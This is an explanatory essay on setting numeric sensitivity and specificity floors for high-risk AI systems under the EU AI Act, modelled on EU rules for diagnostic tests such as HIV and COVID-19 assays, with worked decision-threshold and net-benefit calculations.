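# Setting numeric accuracy thresholds for high-risk AI on the model of diagnostic test regulation

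## What accuracy floors are, and the gap in the AI Act

An accuracy floor is the minimum measured performance a product must show before anyone may sell or use it. Regulators of diagnostic tests often write such floors as numbers. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1107* (2022), for instance, requires a standard laboratory test for HIV antibodies to detect every true positive specimen in its evaluation and reach a specificity of at least 99.5% among blood donors.

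EU law on artificial intelligence has no equivalent accuracy floors. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, including some for schools, police forces and public services. *Article 15* requires these systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no figure. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) found no adopted standard, benchmark, guideline or court ruling that clarifies what "appropriate" means. A company that sells software for detecting cheating in exams cannot learn from the Act whether the software may miss one cheat in ten or one in a hundred, or how many honest students it may wrongly flag.

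### The basic measures

Any test that sorts people into cases and non-cases can make two kinds of mistake. A false negative is a real case that the test misses. A false positive is a non-case that the test reports as a case. Suppose that 10,000 people take a test for a disease and that 100 of them have it. The results might look like this:

| | Real cases | Non-cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 90 | 495 | 585 |
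| Negative result | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the test detects, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The share missed is one minus sensitivity, or 10%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that the test correctly clears, here 9,405 out of 9,900, or 95%. The false positive rate is one minus specificity, or 5%. Prevalence is the share of real cases among the people tested, here 1%.

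A patient with a positive result wants to know how likely it is to be right. This is the positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are real cases. Here it is 90 out of 585, or about 15%, so most people who test positive are healthy. The negative predictive value, the share of negative results that are correct, is 99.9%.

Predictive values depend on prevalence as well as on the test. If doctors give the same test only to patients with symptoms, and 1,000 of the 10,000 have the disease, the test detects 900 cases and produces 450 false positives. Its positive predictive value rises from 15% to 67%. Sensitivity and specificity are more stable, because sensitivity is calculated only from people with the disease and specificity only from people without it. Sensitivity can still change with the mix of cases, since a test may detect advanced disease easily and early disease poorly.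 The European Commission therefore requires makers of tests for certain infections to evaluate them on positive specimens from different stages of disease.

Applying these definitions requires knowing who the real cases are. The EU's regulation on diagnostic tests defines diagnostic sensitivity as the ability to identify a target marker associated with a disease, which is slightly narrower than identifying the disease. Someone who caught HIV very recently may have the virus in their blood before an antibody test can detect any antibodies, so a test can perform perfectly on specimens that contain its marker and still miss an infected person. What counts as an error depends on the reference standard, the best available method of establishing who is really a case. HIV has good reference standards, but it is less obvious what the standard would be for predicting whether a student will struggle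 at university.

Machine-learning researchers use other names for two of these measures: they call sensitivity "recall" and positive predictive value "precision".

### How a useless system scores 99%

In everyday machine-learning usage, accuracy is the share of all results that are correct. Someone choosing on accuracy alone would pick a program that reports a negative for everyone over the test above. The program would be right about all 9,900 non-cases and wrong about the 100 cases, giving it an accuracy of 99% and a sensitivity of zero. The test detects 90 of the 100 cases, but it is right about 9,495 people overall, so its accuracy is only about 95%.

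Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues discuss a skin cancer app advertised as 99.8% accurate in detecting melanoma. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a system that never reported it could score about as well. They point out that the cases to be detected are also rare in fraud detection, the prediction of reoffending and safety components in critical infrastructure.

Overall accuracy also counts one missed melanoma as no worse than one healthy mole sent for a needless check, and few patients would agree. A common alternative is balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. On that measure, the program that never reports a case drops to 50% and the real test scores 92.5%, which is a more sensible ranking. But balanced accuracy also gives the two mistakes fixed weights. In the table, one percentage point of sensitivity is one person and one percentage point of specificity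 is 99 people, so one missed case counts as much as 99 false positives. That ratio comes from the prevalence, not from an assessment of how much harm each mistake does.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues report that when the Commission asked the European standards bodies to write standards for the Act, it explained that accuracy in Article 15 means a system's ability to perform the task it was designed for, and warned against confusing this with statistical accuracy. A numeric requirement under the Act could therefore set a minimum sensitivity and a minimum specificity, as the requirements for HIV tests do.

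### Three things that people call a threshold

Many tests, and most AI systems that classify people, produce a score and report a positive if it is above a cut-off. Raising the cut-off increases specificity but reduces sensitivity. The figures below are invented, but they show a typical pattern for one system at three cut-offs, applied to the same 10,000 people, 100 of whom are real cases.

| Cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cases missed | False positives | Positive predictive value | Overall accuracy |
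|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 97% | 85% | 3 | 1,485 | 6% | 85.1% |
| Middle | 90% | 95% | 10 | 495 | 15% | 95.0% |
| High | 70% | 99% | 30 | 99 | 41% | 98.7% |

Overall accuracy is best at the high cut-off, where the system misses ten times as many cases as it does at the low one.

The floor is a requirement that a regulator or legislator sets for the product. If it were 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, this system would pass at the middle cut-off and fail at the other two, though the software is identical in all three rows. A maker therefore has to commit to one cut-off before anyone can check the product against a floor. A floor on sensitivity also has to be paired with a minimum specificity, because a test that reports a positive for everybody has a sensitivity of 100% and would otherwise pass.

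The action threshold is the probability of being a real case above which acting on a person does more good than harm. At the middle cut-off, a positive result means a 15% chance of disease, which is probably high enough to justify a second blood test but far too low to justify surgery. A better test would not change the action threshold, because the threshold depends on how the action affects people who are cases and people who are not.

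Writers on AI often use "threshold" without saying which of these they mean. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues use it both for cut-offs and for the level of performance a system must reach before deployment. If a regulator announced "a threshold of 90%", people might take it as an instruction about software settings, a condition of sale or a rule about when to act.

### What happens before a diagnostic test goes on sale

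Several bodies regulate diagnostic tests in the EU, starting from each test's intended purpose, meaning the use, users and conditions for which the maker supplies it. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/746* (2017) places each test in one of four classes, A to D, according to that purpose and the test's inherent risk. The maker must carry out a performance evaluation, using study data to establish how well the test detects its marker and, where relevant, the condition behind it. For some tests in class D, the highest-risk class, the Commission has adopted common specifications, which are detailed technical requirements that can include numeric floors. Makers must follow them or, as the European Commission explains, show that they have adopted a solution at least as safe and effective. A notified body, an independent organisation that checks products against EU law,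 then assesses whether a class D test complies. Where the Commission has designated an EU reference laboratory for that kind of test, the laboratory also verifies the test's performance and tests batches of it, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2526* (2025). The notified body still keeps responsibility for the overall assessment, as *From IVDD to IVDR* (2026) notes. The HIV test goes through all of these steps, and meeting the numeric floor is only one part of its assessment.

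### Which AI systems are high-risk, and from when

The AI Act follows the same model of product regulation, in which the law states the result a product must achieve and leaves the technical detail to standards. A system can be high-risk in two ways. The first is to have a use listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers sensitive uses in areas such as education, law enforcement, public services and biometric identification. A listed system can be exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, but its provider must document that assessment. The second is to be a product, or a safety component of a product, that must undergo third-party assessment under existing EU safety legislation. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues give MRI scanners as an example and think that an AI melanoma detector would probably qualify too. This second category includes diagnostic tests, so a test that relies on AI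 can fall under both the diagnostics regulation and the AI Act.

The scope of both routes is not yet settled. In May, the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which give practical examples of what does and does not count as high-risk. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledge that the guidelines will not be binding even in final form, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

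Most of the duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops an AI system and places it on the market. In most cases the provider may assess its own compliance, with supporting documentation. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority, such as a university, a police force or a hospital, and it must follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system performs. This split matters for accuracy because the provider usually chooses and tests the software, while the deployer knows the prevalence among the people it will screen and decides what happens to those who receive a positive result.

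None of the high-risk requirements applies yet. They were generally due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The legislators' reasons, which bear directly on the missing number, were that standards, common specifications and guidance were late, as were the national authorities that would enforce the rules.

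The same amendment exempts systems already on the market before the relevant date unless their design changes significantly afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The European Parliament and Council also narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI features that only add convenience or improve efficiency. They moved machinery onto a separate track, under which the Commission must write matching requirements into the machinery regulation.

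### The premise to be tested

Providers of high-risk systems therefore have at least twelve months before they must show an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and diagnostic regulation is an obvious model for setting that level as a number. Can the steps used to set a floor for a diagnostic test also set one for an exam monitor or a police system?

The argument for this depends on the premise that floors follow from the consequences of missed cases. Undetected HIV in donated blood can infect the recipient, so the law requires that the test miss no infections in its evaluation. If floors are set this way, the same method should work for AI. A regulator could work out what happens to people when an AI system misses a case, decide how much of that harm is tolerable, and calculate the sensitivity required.

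The European Commission's reasons for its HIV test rules only partly support the premise. In the preamble, the Commission cites a significant risk to public health and patient safety, but it also explains that it adopted older specifications and updated them to reflect the state of the art. It requires manufacturers to compare a new test directly with a state-of-the-art device. The numbers may therefore reflect what good tests can already do. A regulator can copy that approach only in fields where good systems exist and somebody has measured them. The 99.5% minimum for specificity also fits the premise poorly, because it limits false positives rather than missed cases.

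Calculating a floor from consequences also raises an ethical objection, because it requires putting both kinds of error on a single scale. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues observe that for melanoma this means weighing a patient's death against the efficiency of a health system, which some people reject outright. They also note that the AI Act's preamble ties accuracy to the state of the art. A provider could read "appropriate" as "about as good as current systems", which would allow a whole field of poor systems to pass.

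## How a floor is calculated from the consequences of errors

The calculation starts with a decision about one person. A doctor thinks that a patient may have a disease and has to choose whether to treat. Let B be the benefit of acting on a real case and C the harm of acting on a non-case. Both measure the difference that acting makes, so even a deadly disease has a B of zero if no treatment helps. If the patient has the disease with probability q, treatment gains B with probability q and costs C with probability 1 − q. On average it does more good than harm when q × B is greater than (1 − q) × C. The two sides are equal when q reaches the action threshold:

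action threshold = C / (B + C)

This formula comes from Pauker and Kassirer. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) ranks their model among the main advances in medical decision-making. The threshold depends only on the ratio of B to C. If treating a real case does 20 times as much good as treating a non-case does harm, the action threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. *Accuracy and clinical utility of near-point-of-care blood tests for predicting incident tuberculosis* (2026) considered similar thresholds, from 2% to 5%, for giving preventive drugs to people exposed to the disease, which it equates to a willingness to treat 20 to 50 people.

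In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added testing as a third option alongside treating and withholding treatment. A doctor should withhold treatment from patients who are very unlikely to have the disease, treat those who are very likely to have it, and test only those in between.

### If the alternative is to act on nobody

A test does good only by changing what people do, so its value depends on what they would do without it. Surgeons do not operate on healthy people in case they have cancer, so for most screening tests the default is to act on nobody. Compared with that default, each true positive gains B, each false positive costs C, and people with negative results end up where they would have been anyway. The test is worth using if the gains are at least as large as the harms. Pepe, Janes and colleagues (2016), in *Early-Phase Studies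 of Biomarkers*, used this reasoning to set targets for new cancer tests. With p for prevalence, the condition is:

sensitivity / (1 − specificity) ≥ ((1 − p) / p) × (C / B)

If 10,000 people are tested for a condition with a prevalence of 1%, a test with a sensitivity of 85% detects 85 of the 100 cases. With a B/C of 20, the benefit of each detected case equals the harm of 20 false positives. The test can therefore produce up to 1,700 false positives among the 9,900 non-cases before the harm outweighs the benefit, so its specificity must be at least 82.8%.

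The 15 missed cases do not count against the test, because without it all 100 would have gone untreated. If the specificity were 95%, the same formula would require a sensitivity of only 25%. Kerr (2021), in *Target Performance for Early Phase Biomarker Research*, works through the realistic case of a test to select women for extra mammograms between the regular ones they have every two years. The expected incidence of breast cancer in that interval is 0.15%. If a health system is willing to give 250 women the extra mammograms to find one cancer, a test with a false positive rate of 5% needs to detect only 13% of the cancers.

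When a disease is rare, the formula requires very high specificity. Ovarian cancer affects about 25 in 100,000 women aged 50 to 64 each year. Kerr supposes that every woman with a positive result has surgery and that nine unnecessary operations are acceptable for each cancer found. Sensitivity must then be at least 444 times the false positive rate, so even a test that detects every cancer needs a specificity of almost 99.8%. If women with a positive result have an ultrasound scan first, and only those positive on both tests have surgery, the multiple falls to 10.6. A test that detects 80% of cancers then needs a specificity of only 92.5%. Kerr warns that this assumes the two tests' errors are independent, which is a big assumption.

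Another ovarian cancer study, *Autoantibodies, antigen-autoantibody complexes and antigens complement CA125 for early detection*, also accepted at most ten operations per cancer found, but it set specificity at 98%. Kerr's calculation permits almost four times as many false positives. The study assumed that ultrasound would remove nine in ten false positives, while Kerr's figures imply about 98 in 100. It also used a somewhat higher incidence and aimed for five operations per cancer to leave a margin.

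### If the alternative is to act on everybody

For some tests the default is the opposite. Doctors may already treat or investigate everyone in a group, and a new test would let them leave some people alone. Its benefit is then the harm it spares the non-cases it clears, and its cost is the benefit lost by the real cases it wrongly clears. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, set out this side of the calculation, with treating everyone as the zero point. The condition becomes:

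specificity / (1 − sensitivity) ≥ (p / (1 − p)) × (B / C)

Suppose prevalence is 20% and B/C is again 20. Among 10,000 people there are 2,000 cases and 8,000 non-cases. A test with a specificity of 70% spares 5,600 people an unnecessary intervention. Since one missed case cancels out the benefit of sparing 20 people, the test can miss at most 280 of the 2,000 cases, and its sensitivity must be at least 86%.

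A useful test can fail this condition. In an example from *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (2016), doctors biopsy every man with a raised level of PSA, a protein that can indicate prostate cancer. Of every 100 such men, 25 have cancer. A new marker would detect 22 of the cancers and spare 25 of the 75 men without cancer a biopsy. If finding a cancer is worth nine unnecessary biopsies, sparing 25 men a biopsy is worth finding about 2.8 cancers. The marker would miss three, so biopsying every man is still slightly better.

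Both conditions can also be stated in terms of the action threshold. If the default is to act on nobody, the share of real cases among people with a positive result must be at or above the threshold. If the default is to act on everybody, the share among people with a negative result must be at or below it. The relevant share is 4.8% in both worked examples, with 85 real cases among 1,785 positives in the first and 280 among 5,880 negatives in the second.

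The better default, acting on everybody or acting on nobody, depends on whether prevalence is above or below the action threshold. With a threshold of 4.8%, acting on nobody is better at a prevalence of 1%, and acting on everybody is better at 20%. A test has to outperform the better default.

Only the second of the two formulas, then, bases the floor directly on missed cases. A regulator or a profession can also do this by capping the number of misses. Korevaar, Gopalakrishna and colleagues (2019) note in *Targeted test evaluation* that for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, it is now common to require that no more than 3% of patients cleared without a scan go on to have a clot within three months. At a prevalence of 20% and a specificity of 70%, capping real cases at 3% of the people cleared would raise the minimum sensitivity from 86% to 91%.

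An existing test changes the calculation again, because missing a case that it would have detected is a real loss. In the example with a prevalence of 1%, if doctors already use a test with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, a replacement with 85% sensitivity would miss five more cases per 10,000 people tested, which are worth 100 false positives. To compensate, it would need a specificity of at least 96.0%, compared with 82.8% if there were no existing test. A floor calculated from consequences can therefore take the state of the art into account. Comparison with existing tests may also explain a demand such as the detection of every positive HIV specimen. Without any test, blood services would presumably use almost all donations, so even a mediocre test would be a great improvement.

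### Net benefit

Researchers often combine the two error rates into a single figure called net benefit. They multiply the number of false positives by C/B, subtract the result from the number of true positives, and divide by the number of people tested. Net benefit is measured in true positives, so a net benefit of 65 per 10,000 people is as good as finding 65 cases with no false positives.

The table below gives the net benefit per 10,000 people for the invented system with three cut-offs, where prevalence is 1%.

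| Cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity | B/C = 10 | B/C = 50 | B/C = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 97% | 85% | −51.5 | 67.3 | 89.6 |
| Middle | 90% | 95% | 40.5 | 80.1 | 87.5 |
| High | 70% | 99% | 60.1 | 68.0 | 69.5 |

Each cut-off is best at one of the three ratios. At a ratio of 10, the low cut-off does more harm than good.

The summary scores that machine-learning researchers commonly report omit this ratio. One of them, the F1 score, combines sensitivity and positive predictive value. *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently* (2025) compares four hypothetical cancer tests at a prevalence of 20% and an action threshold of 5%. The test with the highest F1 score had a net benefit of 0.116, while acting on everyone had a net benefit of 0.158. The published figures imply that this test missed 40% of the cancers. A floor on F1 could therefore admit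 a test that is worse than acting on everyone without testing, and reject a better test.

Balanced accuracy has a similar weakness. Rousson and Zumbrunn used data on 4,658 people to predict who would die of coronary heart disease within 30 years. They chose the cut-off with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, which also maximizes balanced accuracy. This cut-off worked well for an action threshold of about 31%, close to the prevalence of 30%. As the action threshold moved away from that value, the net benefit soon fell below that of treating everyone or treating no one.

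These formulas do not require the test to be a laboratory test. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* (2026) uses net benefit to compare machine-learning systems that screen patients for opioid misuse, at action thresholds from 5% to 50%.

### From a formula to two minimum values

The formulas fix a relationship between the two error rates, so many pairs of sensitivity and specificity satisfy them, including some with a sensitivity too low to be useful. A regulator who wants a separate minimum for each has to choose one pair. Korevaar and colleagues describe a procedure for setting such minimums, which they call "minimally acceptable criteria". They intend the procedure for researchers planning a study, who should set the criteria before they see any data.

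Their main example is a study by Cohen and colleagues of rules for judging from a child's symptoms whether a sore throat is caused by streptococcus bacteria, which antibiotics can treat, or by a virus. The first step is to describe the existing clinical pathway. The patients were children aged 3 to 14 who saw a paediatrician in private practice and had not yet taken antibiotics. French guidelines recommend a rapid test or a throat culture for all of them, but doctors often prescribe antibiotics without testing.

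The second step is to define the new test's role in that pathway. A test can come before an existing one to determine who needs it (triage), follow an existing one (add-on), replace it, or create a new pathway. Triage tests usually need high sensitivity, because a patient wrongly cleared gets no further check. Korevaar and colleagues give the example of a triage test with 99.9% sensitivity and only 30% specificity, which could still be useful because it would spare 30% of healthy patients further testing. Add-on tests generally need higher specificity, since a positive result may lead straight to serious treatment. The sore-throat rules were for triage, so children at very low or very high risk would skip the laboratory test.

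The next inputs are the prevalence, which a review of earlier studies put at 35%, and the consequences of each result. If a rule wrongly classified a child as high risk, the child would take unnecessary antibiotics, which could cause side effects and contribute to antibiotic resistance. If it wrongly classified a child as low risk, the child would go untreated and might infect others or develop complications such as rheumatic fever.

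The researchers then turned these consequences into numbers. They based the sensitivity floor on the views of clinical experts, several of whom thought that a strategy for children's sore throats should detect at least 80% to 90% of cases. They set it at 85%, which meant that about 30 of every 100 children would correctly receive antibiotics. They based the specificity floor on a cap on prescribing. Doctors were giving antibiotics to at least 60% of these children, and the researchers wanted to bring this down to 40%. That allowed 10 unnecessary prescriptions among the 65 children without the infection, so the specificity floor was also about 85%. None of the six rules passed, although one had estimates above both floors and failed only because the study was too small to rule out a lower true performance.

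The procedure makes the reasoning easy to check, but one number in this example came from expert opinion and the other from a policy target, rather than from an estimate of B and C. Capping all positive results also has the odd effect of requiring higher specificity from a more sensitive test, whereas the net benefit formula would allow that test more false positives. If a rule detected 95% of infections, 33 of the 40 permitted prescriptions would go to real cases, so its specificity would have to rise to about 90%.

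### Where the weights come from

B and C are rarely known directly, but one way to estimate their ratio is from what doctors already accept in a comparable situation. Kerr does this for patients with stage 1 colon cancer, who do not normally receive chemotherapy after surgery. Stage 3 patients do, and without it their risk of recurrence is 30%. If chemotherapy is worthwhile at that risk, the action threshold for stage 1 patients can be no higher than 30%, which is the value Kerr uses. About 10% of stage 1 patients have a recurrence within a year, so a test to select them for chemotherapy would need a sensitivity about 3.9 times its false positive rate. No test with a false positive rate above 26% could qualify, even if it detected every recurrence. This method is quick and uses real decisions, but it assumes that current practice weighs B and C correctly.

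Trial data on what a treatment does to patients could in principle supply both numbers. But Djulbegovic and colleagues report that thresholds from the original model have typically looked implausibly different from those doctors seem to use. They suggest one reason is double counting. If the "disease" is a future event, such as another blood clot, analysts may count the clot once in the probability and again in the benefit. For such cases, they propose a threshold equal to the harm of treatment divided by the share of events it prevents. If a drug prevented 80% of clots and caused equally serious bleeding in 2% of patients, it would be worth taking when the risk of a clot exceeded 2.5%.

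When a test informs a decision about a whole population, researchers can model the decision and work back to the accuracy it requires. Kazienga, Coffeng and colleagues (2025), in *Target product profiles for new diagnostics to inform strongyloidiasis control programs*, did this for an intestinal worm infection that health authorities control by treating entire communities. The programme tests a sample of schoolchildren and gives out the drug if the true prevalence appears to be above 10%. The researchers allowed at most a 5% chance of stopping treatment too early when the true prevalence was 12.5%, and a 25% chance (10% under a stricter standard) of continuing unnecessarily when it was 7.5%. They then simulated surveys of five to ten schools with 676 hypothetical tests.

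Specificity had to be at least 72%, or 84% under the stricter standard. Sensitivity could be as low as 50%, the lowest value tested. An earlier model by Levecke, Coffeng and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of the required performance*, helps to explain this result. If 2% of 1,000 people are infected and a test has 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, it will produce about 212 positives, of which 196 are false. A survey can allow for a known share of missed infections by lowering the number of positives that triggers treatment, but many false positives make it hard to tell one prevalence from another.

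The consequences of errors determine these floors, and missed infections count for little because the harm comes from a wrong decision about the community. The floors also depend on the survey budget, since a larger sample can make up for a worse test. The limits on risk are judgements. Kazienga and colleagues took them from earlier work and describe the 7.5% and 12.5% limits as arbitrary.

The most direct method is to ask people what error rates they would accept. *Unmet needs in cellulitis diagnosis* (Cross, Baple and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 British health professionals about a possible test for cellulitis, a bacterial skin infection that doctors often confuse with other conditions. Eighteen accepted a sensitivity of 90%. Four said that missing one case in ten was unacceptable, largely because colleagues would distrust such a test and prescribe antibiotics anyway. The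 interviewees agreed less on false positives; ten accepted a rate of 20% and nine thought it too high. Specialist pharmacists, microbiologists and others responsible for limiting antibiotic use tended to care most about specificity, so the choice of interviewees could change the floor.

The wording of the questions could also change the floor. The interviewers had explained the concepts with examples of 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and Cross and colleagues acknowledge that this may have influenced the answers. Eighteen people agreed to 90% just after the interviewer had mentioned it, which is weak evidence that it is the right floor. Answers also vary between surveys. In one that Korevaar and colleagues cite, 67 of 84 paediatricians were willing to miss no more than 5% of streptococcal throat infections, which implies a minimum sensitivity of 95%. Cohen and colleagues settled on 85%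 for the same disease.

In a discrete choice experiment, participants choose repeatedly between two options as one of them gets worse, and researchers infer the weights from the point at which participants switch, rather than asking for a number directly. Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013), in *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, offered patients and health professionals a choice between two scans for bowel cancer. One scan found one more cancer per 5,000 people but produced more false positives, each of which would lead to an unnecessary colonoscopy. The median professional accepted 1,250 extra false positives for the extra cancer. The median patient accepted 4,250, the highest number on offer. Participants had been told that colonoscopy perforates the bowel in about one person in 500, so the typical patient accepted eight or nine perforations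 to find one more cancer.

Those answers would strongly affect a floor. The standard scan in the experiment had 85% sensitivity and 95% specificity and, at a prevalence of 0.2%, would spare about 3,160 people a colonoscopy for each cancer it missed. The scan is easily better than sending everyone for a colonoscopy by the professionals' ratio, but it does worse by the patients' ratio, at least if colonoscopy finds every cancer. It is hard to know how far to trust such answers. A quarter of the participants would not give up any sensitivity, however many false positives that would prevent. Another 16 at first took the same position but changed their minds after the researchers showed them more about the harms.

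### Whether the two harms share a scale

All of these methods put B and C on a single scale, which some people reject when one of the harms is a death. The participants who refused to trade may have held this view, though some may have found the task confusing.

Any decision rule implies a ratio between the harms of the two kinds of error, whether or not anyone states it. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* explains that a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A pair of floors implies a range of ratios. At a prevalence of 35%, a sore-throat rule that just meets floors of 85% for both sensitivity and specificity is better than treating every child only if B/C is below about 10.5, and better than treating none only if B/C is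 above about 0.3. Anyone who thinks that treating an infected child is worth 15 unnecessary prescriptions should therefore reject those floors.

I find no way around that arithmetic, but it settles less than it seems to.

The reply shows that a regulator cannot avoid a trade-off between the two errors, but not which trade-off is right. Patients and professionals in the bowel cancer experiment differed on this by a factor of more than three. A regulator might also have chosen a floor for other reasons, such as what existing tests can do. The implied range is then a side effect of that choice, but people can still examine and dispute it.

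Regulators do not have to agree on an exact ratio. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) recommends plotting net benefit across a range of preferences and looking for the test that does best throughout. Regulators can likewise calculate the floor for a range of ratios to see how much their disagreement matters. In the example with a prevalence of 20% and a specificity of 70%, a B/C of 10 requires a sensitivity of at least 72%, and a B/C of 30 requires at least 91%.

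Pepe and colleagues note that their method aims at a net benefit on average and assumes some uniformity in what people gain and lose. In medicine, the person tested is usually the one who gains from a correct result and suffers from a wrong one. Averaging across a population is harder to defend when one person benefits and another is harmed, as often happens outside medicine. Pepe and colleagues also say that a test that meets its target still needs studies of what happens to patients when doctors use it.

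## Minimum sensitivity and specificity in force for diagnostic tests

EU and US regulators give reasons for the minimums now in force, but they do not publish calculations like those in the previous section. The premise can still be tested by comparing the minimums with those reasons and with the values the formulas would have given.

### Specimens, sample sizes and acceptance criteria

Each requirement in the European Commission's regulation on common specifications specifies a kind of specimen, a minimum number of specimens and an acceptance criterion, because a floor of 99.5% means little without rules on which specimens a maker must test and how many. The table gives the main requirements for seven kinds of test. Antibody tests detect the immune system's response to a virus, while antigen tests detect proteins of the virus itself. HTLV is a virus that causes leukaemia in a small minority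 of carriers.

| Test | Positive specimens | Sensitivity criterion | Negative specimens | Specificity criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV antibody, laboratory | 400 HIV-1, 100 HIV-2 | All detected | 5,000 blood donors | At least 99.5% |
| HIV antibody, rapid | 400 HIV-1, 100 HIV-2 | All detected | 1,000 blood donors | At least 99% |
| HIV antibody, confirmatory | 200 HIV-1, 100 HIV-2 | None reported as negative | 200 blood donors | No false positives |
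| Hepatitis C antibody, laboratory | 400 | All detected | 5,000 blood donors | At least 99.5% |
| HTLV antibody, laboratory | 300 HTLV-I, 100 HTLV-II | All detected | 5,000 blood donors | At least 99.5% |
| SARS-CoV-2 antigen, laboratory | 100 from the first week of symptoms | Over 85% | 300 uninfected people | Over 99% |
| SARS-CoV-2 antigen, rapid | 100 from the first week of symptoms | Over 80% | 300 uninfected people | Over 98% |

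The rules set the composition of the HIV panel as well as its size. For a laboratory test, the HIV-1 specimens must include 40 that are not subtype B, the most common subtype in western Europe, and at least three of every available subtype. Another 25 of the positive specimens must be serum no more than a day old. The 5,000 donations must be consecutive, come from at least two centres and include some from first-time donors. These rules make it hard for a manufacturer to pass by choosing easy specimens. However, the result does not estimate how many infections the test would detect in ordinary use, because the panel contains a higher proportion of rare subtypes than a clinic would see.

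The criterion becomes stricter as the number of specimens increases. If specimens behaved like a random sample, a test with a true sensitivity of 99.5% would have an 8% chance of detecting all 500 infections in the HIV panel, compared with a 61% chance of detecting all of them in a panel of 100.

For sensitivity, the Commission requires that "all true positive specimens shall be identified as positive", but it defines a true positive as a specimen that the device has classified correctly. Every test would meet this requirement if it were read literally. The Commission evidently means that the test must detect every specimen known to contain the marker.

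For specificity, a floor of 99.5% across 5,000 donors allows at most 25 false positives. The Commission bases specificity on specimens that react repeatedly, so a false reaction that disappears on retesting does not count. The floor therefore applies to testing and retesting together.

Some requirements set no numeric minimum for accuracy. Makers of HIV antibody tests, for example, must evaluate them on at least 200 hospital patients but need only identify any limits on specificity. They must also use at least 30 seroconversion panels, which are series of blood samples taken from one person as antibodies first appear. Sensitivity at that stage must "represent the state of the art". Most of the requirements for tests that detect HIV's genetic material use the same phrase instead of a number. Makers of reagents for ABO blood groups must test at least 3,000 specimens and show performance comparable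 to state-of-the-art devices already on the EU market. The Commission sets no numeric minimum for these reagents, even though a transfusion of the wrong ABO group can kill.

Panels like these depend on specimens that can run out. MedTech Dive reports that the trade association MedTech Europe objected to the draft regulation because some required specimens seemed impossible to obtain. One was blood containing genotype 6 hepatitis C virus but no antibodies to it. The Commission kept the requirement but lets makers justify the absence of a genotype they cannot find.

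Home tests must meet the same requirements as professional tests. Makers of HIV self-tests must also carry out studies with lay users, including at least 200 people known to be positive and 400 who do not know their status. The US regulator, by contrast, has approved a home HIV test that fell below its own recommended minimum.

### How far the consequences explain the EU numbers

Some differences between the rows do fit the consequences of errors. A confirmatory test follows a positive first result, so a false positive at this stage could leave a healthy person with a diagnosis of HIV. The European Commission allows no false positives among 200 donors. The test may not report an infected specimen as negative, but it may report one as indeterminate, which would normally lead to more testing.

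The difference between HIV and COVID-19 tests is harder to interpret. A rapid antigen test for COVID-19 is allowed to miss almost a fifth of positive specimens, while an HIV test is allowed to miss none. The harm from a missed case could explain part of this gap, since untreated HIV is usually fatal and most people recover from COVID-19. Technology could also explain it, because the 80% minimum sensitivity is measured against tests such as PCR, which copy the virus's genetic material and can detect amounts too small for an antigen test. The Commission also requires less of rapid antigen tests than of laboratory ones, although a missed infection does the same harm with either. A faster result might justify some loss of sensitivity, but the Commission does not give that reason.

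One provision connects accuracy to harm by allowing makers of SARS-CoV-2 antigen tests to report sensitivity separately for different amounts of virus and in relation to the threshold of infectivity. A reader can then see whether the people a test misses are likely to infect others. However, every missed specimen still counts equally in determining whether a test meets the minimum sensitivity.

The matching rows for HIV, hepatitis C and HTLV are stronger evidence against the premise. Doctors can cure most hepatitis C infections with tablets. They can control HIV but rarely cure it, and they have no drug that clears HTLV, though most carriers never become ill from it. The infections also differ in prevalence, so a calculation from B, C and prevalence would be unlikely to give all three the same minimum specificity, 99.5% for laboratory tests and 99% for rapid tests.

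For blood donation, the floor is much stricter than the basic formula requires. Suppose that one donation in 10,000 contains HIV and that the alternative to testing is to use every donation. With a test that detects every infection and has a specificity of 99.5%, a blood service would discard about 50 safe donations for each infected one. If preventing one infected transfusion is worth 1,000 safe donations, a specificity of only 90% would satisfy the formula. A blood service could hardly cope with losing a tenth of its supply, and the harm of each loss would rise as stocks ran low. But existing tests are much better than 90%, so nobody needs to work out how great that harm would be.

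The required comparison with a state-of-the-art device therefore explains the numbers better. Manufacturers must also use state-of-the-art devices to establish which specimens are positive. If results disagree, they must try to resolve the discrepancy with further tests, a different method or marker, the patient's clinical history or later specimens. For some SARS-CoV-2 antibody tests, the Commission sets both a fixed minimum and a requirement to be at least as sensitive overall as the comparison device. The comparison requirement becomes stricter as tests improve, without any change in the law.

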